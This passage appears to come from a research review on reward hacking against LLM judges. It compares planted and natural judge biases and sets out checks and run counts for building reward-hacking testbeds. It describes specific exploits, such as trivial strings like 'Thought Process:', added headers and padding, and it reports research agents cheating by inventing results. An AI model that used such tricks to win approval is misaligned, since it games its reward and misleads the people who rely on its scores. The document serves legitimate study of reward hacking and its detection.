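Su didn't test whether the new prompt was the reason later runs stayed clean. Only one of the 12 runs with the original judge had hacked. If each later run had the same one-in-12 chance, 12 more runs would all stay clean about 35% of the time, and it would take about 35 clean runs to bring that below 5%. Su doesn't say how many later runs there were. Grading the saved answers from the hacked run with the new prompt would test this without more training. If the judge still accepted about 31% of them, the bias would still be there and the later policies would not have learned to exploit it.

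Another project trained a policy with the same template and GPT-4o as the judge. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that less capable judges may accept very long wrong answers and so cause reward hacking. In Su's run, even GPT-4o had this kind of weakness.

The layout bias has advantages as a planted flaw because it is large, the judge applies it consistently, and a text search can count headers. But the policy exploited it in only one run, and nobody has published a replication.

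### Trivial strings that win approval

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, also found a judge bias by accident. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged its answers by comparing them with reference answers. The 7B model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94.26% of its answers contained only the words "Thought Process:". The judge accepted about 90% of these answers.

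The researchers then tried ten such strings on a range of judges, using five sets of questions. The strings included a blank space, a colon, "Solution" and "Let's solve this problem step by step." Every judge in the table was given the correct answer to each question.

| Judge | Average acceptance | Highest for any string and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
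| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The averages combine subjects with very different rates. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space for 57.7% of the competition problems in MATH but for none of the questions in a general set.

Small changes to the judge's prompt could remove the flaw or create it. When Zhao and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-72B only the answer and the reference, without the question, its average acceptance fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school maths, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions. They suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and compare their own solution with the reference, ignoring the answer they are supposed to grade. Asking Qwen2.5-7B to reason first, and taking the majority of five verdicts, raised its acceptance on grade-school maths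 from 12.8% to 87.6%.

Further training can also remove the flaw. Ordinary training as a judge, on 160,000 graded answers, removed most of it from a version of Qwen2.5-7B, which then accepted the strings only 1.1% of the time on average. Adding 20,000 examples that targeted the flaw, all empty opening sentences marked wrong, lowered the rate to 0.1%.

Newer judges vary just as widely. Lyu and colleagues tested two models from 2026 with the same prompt on 471 maths problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of them, but "Thought process:" on only 3.2%. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% and "True" on 0.4%, and never accepted any of the other strings.

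The two models differ in size as well as version, so this doesn't prove that an update fixed the flaw. Either way, a testbed built on the lone brace would have nothing left to exploit after a switch to the newer model, and the provider of a commercial judge may make that switch.

The prompt for both models left out the question, so omitting it does not guarantee that a judge will reject trivial strings. Other parts of the setup also matter a lot. Without the question, Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 12.1% of MATH problems in tests by Zhao and colleagues, but on 86% of problems in tests by Lyu and colleagues, who used a different prompt and different problems. A published acceptance rate is therefore a reason to test a judge, but it cannot replace the test.

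### Exploitation in rubric training

A blank answer is obviously wrong, so experimenters can recognize that hack without a second judge. The natural flaws in rubric training are harder to identify. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the weak training judge, gpt-oss-120b as the strong one, and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the reference.

The exploitation rate, calculated every 25 steps, is the weighted share of newly credited rubric items that all three panel members reject. Because all three must reject an item, the measure probably misses some undeserved credit. *Rubric Dropout* uses a related measure, the overclaim fraction, which counts every item that the training judge credits and a stronger judge rejects. This includes items the policy was already wrongly credited for before training, whereas the exploitation rate covers only what the policy has just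 learned.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These runs trained a 7-billion-parameter policy. With 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies and the weak medical judge, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Each configuration had only one training run, but a pattern that recurs at three sizes is unlikely to be due to chance.

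The weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but the mix of causes was nearly identical for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. The most common cause, at 32.9%, was crediting an answer that met only one part of a two-part requirement. This flaw varies far less from judge to judge than a bias toward braces does.

This bias would still make an awkward planted flaw. More than a third of new credits in medicine were already undeserved at the first measurement, so there is no clean period before the hacking to compare with. An answer that meets half of a requirement also has some real merit. A text search can't find the flaw, so every measurement needs verdicts from three expensive models.

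Another flaw lies in the rubrics, so replacing the judge doesn't fix it. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or for avoiding something. During training, the share of inclusion items that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its performance on the other items fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

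The panel preferred the medical policy trained by the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. Longer answers with more claims would produce this pattern, although the researchers did not test the cause by changing the rubrics.

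### The three routes compared

| | Reward bonus | Judge prompt | Existing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size | Experimenters set it | They estimate it by rescoring, and can reword the prompt | They estimate it, and can't adjust it |
| Consistency | Depends on the detector's errors | Varies between prompts and answers | Varies with the wording, subject and judge, and may vanish with an update |
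| Discoverability | They can choose a common feature | They can choose a common feature | The judge dictates the feature, which may be too rare |
| Separation from quality | The logs show the bonus separately | Takes a second score without the instruction | Takes an answer key, human raters or other judges |
| Measurable exploitation | They know what to count from the start | They know what to count from the start | They know only if they found the bias before training |
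| Realism | Lowest, with one fixed price for one feature | Moderate, like a carelessly worded rubric | Highest |
| Cost | A second check of every answer | One judge call in training, more for rescoring | No setup, but a search, outside grading and perhaps many runs without hacking |

The bonus does best on effect size, consistency and separation from quality. It ties with the judge prompt on discoverability and measurable exploitation, and it is the least realistic of the three. To score a detector or compare two remedies, experimenters need to know what caused the hacking and how large the incentive was, and only the bonus fixes both in advance. A judge prompt makes sense for studying the wording of instructions, such as how a phrase like "be supportive" affects a policy.

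The argument for using an existing bias is that its form is irregular. Someone designing a flaw to plant would be unlikely to think of a made-up "Key context" section. A trick also works on real judges for only some questions, and real judges have several biases at once. Wang and colleagues planted one bias per run and left combinations for later work, so their testbed can't show how biases compete or reinforce each other.

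Natural flaws can also take many runs to produce any hacking. Gupta and Joshi describe one judge with a natural flaw. Training against it collapsed in five of ten otherwise identical runs, mostly into empty answers. That rate is enough for a study with a large budget, but anyone who needs hacking every time would waste half their runs.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports the same problem in collecting examples of cheating by AI agents that carry out research tasks. The agents rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it, and they did so in only a few ways, such as inventing results. The researchers found 41 natural examples and wrote cheating into another 128 transcripts, which gave them a wide range of cheats whose type and position they knew.

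### Whether results on injected flaws carry over

Gupta and Joshi compare studies of planted and natural errors and conclude that natural checkers "behave likewise" once the policy finds the trigger. The extreme cases are similar, in that a planted reward for the word "python" and a natural tendency to reward "Thought Process:" both led to policies that solved almost nothing. But the studies used different policies, tasks and algorithms. In both, the policy also used the trick instead of giving a real answer, so they are a poor guide to what happens when a good answer can also earn the bonus.

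Experiments by Lyu and colleagues allow a closer comparison. Their policy began to exploit an engineered judge after about 300 accepted samples. In the main runs, where the judges' flaws were natural, it took between 234 and 804. The policy, algorithm and number of answers per step were the same, which suggests that a policy learns from an undeserved reward in much the same way whether the flaw is planted or natural. However, the engineered judge was tested in only one run, and fine-tuning helped the policy exploit the natural flaws.

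The most direct evidence comes from *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026). They trained two models to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if the judge rejected it, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. The judges returned a probability that an answer was correct, and Yue and Vance set the acceptance threshold so strictly that a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

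At that threshold, the judges rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. A Llama model was trained against one of these judges and then tested on questions it had not trained on. It answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former capitals it had known before training, but it still answered questions about present-day capitals.

Yue and Vance then replaced a judge with a copy of its rejections on the training questions. Models trained on the copy refused former capitals just as models trained by the real judge had. The training data contained only 12 correct answers about former capitals, so the researchers could edit those verdicts by hand and leave everything else alone:

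| Of the 12 correct answers, number rejected | Llama: former capitals refused | Qwen: former capitals refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

An artificial copy of a natural flaw thus had the same effect as the original, and the edits showed that most of that effect came from 12 verdicts. This is the kind of test needed to establish transfer. However, it covers a judge wrongly rejecting correct answers, while reward hacking depends on a judge approving answers that don't deserve it.

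Only some kinds of undeserved approval changed how models answered new questions. When a lenient judge accepted a particular wrong answer, the model memorized it for that question, and almost nothing carried over to others. When Yue and Vance rewarded long answers, the models wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Length, closing phrases and layout don't depend on the subject. The features planted in CHERRL don't either, so they are more likely to spread to new questions, as natural style biases do.

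The match between natural and planted flaws is less certain for detectors. A detector that recognizes one repeated phrase may miss a mixture of headers, length and invented context. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined hacking examples from 11 public datasets, some deliberately elicited and some not. Four of the strongest detectors were 11 to 16 points less accurate on two datasets of tool-using agents than on the other sources. The datasets also differ in length, task and type of hack, so the drop can't be attributed to how the hacks arose, but it shows that a good score on one source is weak evidence of how a detector will do on another.

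On this evidence, broad findings from planted flaws probably hold for natural ones. Policies learn errors that recur, and they learn them sooner when the rewards come more often. Exact figures, such as an onset at step 91 or the effect of a 0.5 bonus, are specific to the testbed that produced them.

A direct test for undeserved approval would start with a judge whose natural bias has been measured. Researchers would add a bonus of the same average size to a judge without that bias, then train the same policy against each. If reward hacking began at the same point and did the same damage with both judges, the natural bias's irregularity would matter little. If not, researchers could vary the bonus across prompts as the natural bias varies, to test whether the irregularity caused the difference.

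### Keeping the flaw and controlling the policy

Lyu and colleagues kept the judges' natural flaws but used fine-tuning to control how often the policy produced the strings. The reward therefore keeps its natural irregularity, and the experimenters still know what to count.

Seeding can make up for a policy that rarely uses a trick, but not for a judge that hardly ever accepts it. In their main runs, with 256 answers per step, no trick took off below 1.92 rewarded exploits per step. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepts a lone brace 84.7% of the time, so the policy would have to write one in about 0.9% of its answers to reach that level. Qwen3.8-27B accepts "Thought process:" so rarely that the policy would have to write it in half of its answers, and such a policy is broken before training starts. Experimenters who want a natural flaw to last should choose a judge whose weights they can download, and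 keep the weights, prompt and sampling settings fixed.

The same method could turn Su's accident into a repeatable experiment. Researchers would fine-tune Qwen3-4B on a small share of answers with headers and "Key context" sections, then train one copy with the long grading template and another with the five-line prompt. If the layout spread only under the long template, the change of judge would explain why the hack didn't reappear in later runs. If it spread under both, those runs probably avoided the hack by chance.

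## Screening a candidate bias step by step

Training a policy is the most compute-intensive way to find out that a bias doesn't work. Wang and colleagues used about 2,000 H100 GPU hours to train the CHERRL policies. Their paper reports 14 runs (the eight settings, four more with other bonus sizes and two on the clean reward alone), so each run took roughly 140 hours if there were no others. Lyu and colleagues used a smaller policy and mostly small judges, and needed a total of about 242 GPU hours. Of those, audits took 12 hours and pilots took 25, while a single main run took 4.8 hours on average.

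### Eight checks, cheapest first

Most unsuitable candidates should fail before any training starts. The stopping points in the table are judgement calls.

| Check | Sample | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the feature as an exact rule | 50 answers, marked by two people | They still disagree on more than two answers after a rewrite |
| 2. Validate the detector | 200 answers with the feature, 1,000 without | It misses more than 20 of the 200, or flags any of the 1,000 |
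| 3. Score paired answers with both judges | 400 answers, with and without the feature | The clean score moves by more than a tenth of the bonus, or the biased score by less than one within-group standard deviation |
| 4. Sample the starting policy | 4,000 answers | More than half already have the feature |
| 5. Ask the policy for the feature | 100 requests | Fewer than half succeed |
| 6. Calculate rewarded exploits per step | No new data | There are fewer than 2 (seed the feature, plan a much longer run or drop it) |
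| 7. Run a pilot | One run, to the end of the predicted onset range | Prevalence hasn't risen by 5 points |
| 8. Train in full | Five biased runs and five on the clean reward | Two biased runs show no hacking |

The second check needs many answers without the feature because false alarms can account for most of the bonuses when the feature is rare. If a detector flags none of n answers that lack the feature, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 answers. After repairing a detector, experimenters should test it on fresh answers, since it will do well on the ones they used to repair it.

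For the fourth check, 4,000 answers measure a propensity of 1% to within about 0.3 points at 95% confidence:

1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / 4,000) = 0.0031

A small sample can miss a rare feature. If 0.5% of answers have it, the chance that none of 300 sampled answers has it is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%. With 4,000 answers, that chance is practically zero.

This arithmetic assumes the answers are independent, but Lyu and colleagues drew 16 answers to each of 250 problems, and answers to the same problem tend to be alike. With a correlation of 0.1 between them, the variance would be 1 + 15 × 0.1 = 2.5 times as large, and the margin would grow from 0.3 to 0.5 points. Drawing one answer to each of 4,000 prompts avoids this, but experimenters also need several answers to the same prompt to measure how much clean scores vary within it.

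The sixth check takes no extra work and can prevent a whole set of wasted runs. Lyu and colleagues considered Qwen3.8-27B as a judge but didn't train against it, because it accepted their tricks so rarely that they expected at most 0.17 rewarded exploits per step.

They also checked whether sampling error could overturn a prediction. For the runs with two tricks, they resampled their audit data 2,000 times and trained a policy only if the prediction held in at least 90% of the resamples. One pair of tricks reached only 55% to 66%, even after they rebuilt the policies, so they replaced it with another pair.

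Pilots are better at confirming a candidate than at ruling one out. Onsets in CHERRL ranged from step 68 to step 478, so a 100-step pilot would have missed four of the six biases that eventually worked. A flat reward curve is also a poor reason to stop. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed training runs on small budgets, reports that reward curves trailed the policy's real ability by about 50 to 100 steps. Counting how often the feature appears is more sensitive than watching the reward. With a bonus of 0.36, a rise in prevalence from 2% to 10% adds only 0.03 to the average proxy reward, which is easy to miss in a noisy curve.

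During full training, a judge from a different model family should regrade a sample of answers every 20 steps or so, as in *Rubric Dropout*. That study also tracks the ordinary training reward, to check that a remedy for hacking isn't simply slowing all learning. The experimenter can reuse the clean-reward runs for several candidates by counting each candidate feature in the same saved answers.

### Three candidates for a medical task

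Suppose an experimenter wants to plant a bias in a judge for medical question answering and is considering a fixed closing phrase, answer length and a rigid three-part format. Each training step has 256 answers, clean scores have a within-group standard deviation of 0.12, and the planned bonus is three times that, or 0.36. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Check | Closing phrase | Length | Three-part format |
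|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Last sentence contains "feel free to" | More than 300 words | Exactly three headers: Assessment, Advice, Follow-up |
| Detector hits | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 | 194 of 200 |
| Detector false alarms | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Change in clean score | +0.01 | +0.09 | −0.02 |
| Propensity | 80 of 4,000 (2%) | Not tested | 2 of 4,000 (0.05%) |
| Success on request | 99 of 100 | Not tested | 66 of 100 |
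| Rewarded exploits per step | 5.1 | Not tested | 0.12 |
| Decision | Run a pilot | Reject | Seed |

**The closing phrase passes.** A text search finds it, it hardly changes the clean judge's scores, and the policy already writes it about five times per step. The curve that Lyu and colleagues fitted to their hacking onsets predicts that hacking will start at about step 52, with a 90% range of 28 to 98. It comes from a smaller policy doing maths, so it is only a rough guide to the pilot's length, here about 100 steps. If the phrase spreads in the pilot, the runs on the clean reward will show how much it would have spread without the planted bias.

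**Length fails the third check.** It is the easiest of the three features to measure, but adding relevant detail to the answers raised the clean score by 0.09, a quarter of the size of the bonus. Padding them with repetition might not have raised it at all. Longer answers get the bonus either way, so a policy that writes them could be padding or covering more of what a patient needs to know.

Real medical rubrics have this problem. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model, notes that longer answers tend to meet more of HealthBench's criteria, and reports both ordinary and length-adjusted scores. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports a direct test in which two models gave concise, default and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. Both models scored higher with detailed answers than with concise ones, as median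 length rose from about 500 to 1,900 characters for one model and from about 820 to 2,520 for the other.

A judge can produce this pattern without favoring length. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six model configurations answer and grade 24 open-ended exam questions. Among answers to the same question, length correlated with score at 0.6 to 0.7, but a comparison across the models that wrote the answers showed no sign that the judges were rewarding length itself. The most likely explanation is that complete answers are longer.

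Length also varies between training runs that differ only in their random choices. In *QLPO* (2026), a study of how to shorten answers, average length after ordinary GRPO training had a standard deviation of about 12% across three runs for each of two models, so a modest increase in length could be chance. An experimenter who wants a flaw of this kind could reward a specific sort of padding, such as repeating the first sentence at the end, and start again from the first check.

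**The three-part format needs seeding or a much longer run.** It appeared in two of 4,000 answers, so the 95% interval for its propensity runs from about 0.006% to 0.18%. Even the upper end gives only 0.45 rewarded exploits per step. The fitted curve puts onset at around step 2,400, but this extrapolates far beyond the data. A looser rule, such as any three headers, would match more often but would also catch many ordinary medical answers.

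To get two rewarded exploits per step, the policy has to use the format in about 0.8% of its answers. In the two-trick runs by Lyu and colleagues, tricks that made up 1% of the fine-tuning examples appeared in only 0.4% to 0.7% of the policy's answers, while tricks that made up 2% appeared in 1.9% to 2.6%. It is therefore safer to include the format in 2% of the examples, or 40 in 2,000. A format may be harder to learn than a short string, so the experimenter should sample another 4,000 answers after fine-tuning to check how often the policy uses it.

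The share of cheats in the fine-tuning data can also affect how often a model ends up cheating. Khalifa and colleagues varied this share in a set of 2,000 examples. With 5% cheats, two of the three models levelled off at cheating rates of about 19% and 40%, compared with 45% to 52% at the higher shares. When they removed the cheats from Qwen2.5-7B's fine-tuning data and repeated the training, the model no longer learned to cheat, which shows that those examples had caused the cheating, rather than fine-tuning in general.

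The decisions about the phrase and the format match CHERRL's results on HealthBench, where the policy exploited closings like "feel free" but not a rigid format.

### How many runs a claim of reliability needs

A planted flaw is reliable if it produces hacking in nearly every run. When all n runs show hacking, the 95% lower limit on the true success rate is 0.05^(1/n):

| Runs, all with hacking | True success rate is probably at least |
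|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |

Five runs is a sensible minimum. A flaw that produces hacking half the time, like the natural one Gupta and Joshi describe, has a 1 in 8 chance of doing so in all of three runs, but only a 1 in 32 chance in all of five. Even if all five runs produce hacking, the flaw could still fail 40% of the time.

Wang and colleagues trained only once in each of their eight main settings, though they repeated their detector tests. The closest they came to repeating the training was a set of runs with three bonus sizes. The lexical bias on HealthBench and the format bias on VerInstruct led to hacking in all of these runs, which is encouraging for those two settings. For the other four settings where hacking emerged, the paper shows that the bias can lead to hacking but not how often it does.

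Lyu and colleagues used three random seeds for each combination of judge and difficulty, but the doses of the tricks also varied between seeds. On hard problems, the policy exploited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in one of the three seeds, the only one in which any trick received more than 1.92 rewards per step. The doses probably explain this difference better than chance does, so the result doesn't show that the flaw works a third of the time.

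Comparing two conditions, such as training with and without a remedy, takes a different calculation. Verma gives the standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level:

runs per condition ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between repeat runs of the same setup. The variation between checkpoints of a single run can't replace it. Verma's repeat runs had a σ of about 5 points of accuracy, so detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 runs per condition, a 3-point difference 44, and a 2-point difference nearly 100. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, gives similar numbers, with about 11 runs for a 6.3-point difference and 40 for a 3.2-point difference.

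If HealthBench scores vary as much between runs, three or four runs per condition would be enough to confirm the 11.3-point loss from self-praise in CHERRL. Confirming the 3-point loss from the lexical bias would take 44 runs per condition. At 140 GPU hours per run, two conditions would take over 12,000 GPU hours, so experimenters who need this precision should use a smaller policy model.

Large changes in onset are cheaper to detect. If onsets vary by 20 steps between runs, a remedy that delays hacking by 40 steps needs only about four runs per condition. (The formula is slightly optimistic for numbers this small, so one or two more would be prudent.)

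Experimenters have to measure σ for the feature they planted, because some habits vary far more from run to run than others. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three otherwise identical runs all reasoned in the intended language every time, but the share of answers without the required final line ranged from 3% to 41%.

### What to report

Other researchers can reuse a planted flaw only if they know how it performed at every check. A report should include:

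- The exact rule, the detector's hits and false alarms as counts, and the bonus size next to the within-group standard deviation of the clean scores.
- The feature's propensity before training, also as a count ("2 of 4,000"), with the prompts and the starting policy. If the experimenters seeded the feature, the report should give the dose and the propensity afterwards.
- The onset in every run, and the feature's prevalence in the runs on the clean reward.
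- Any predictions, with the date on which the experimenters recorded them, so that readers can check that they came before the results.
- Candidates that failed a check, and the check they failed.

Summary figures should include runs without hacking. Suppose hacking begins at steps 80, 95 and 110 in three runs and does not begin within 500 steps in two others. The median onset over all five runs is 110. Leaving out the two runs without hacking would lower it to 95 and make the bias look reliable, even though it led to hacking in only three of five runs.

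Flaws that no policy exploited are also worth publishing because they help researchers estimate how many rewarded exploits per step a trick needs to spread. Lyu and colleagues could make this estimate only because they also had data on tricks that never spread. Wang and colleagues publish the training curves for their two failures, which would be more useful alongside the features' starting propensities.
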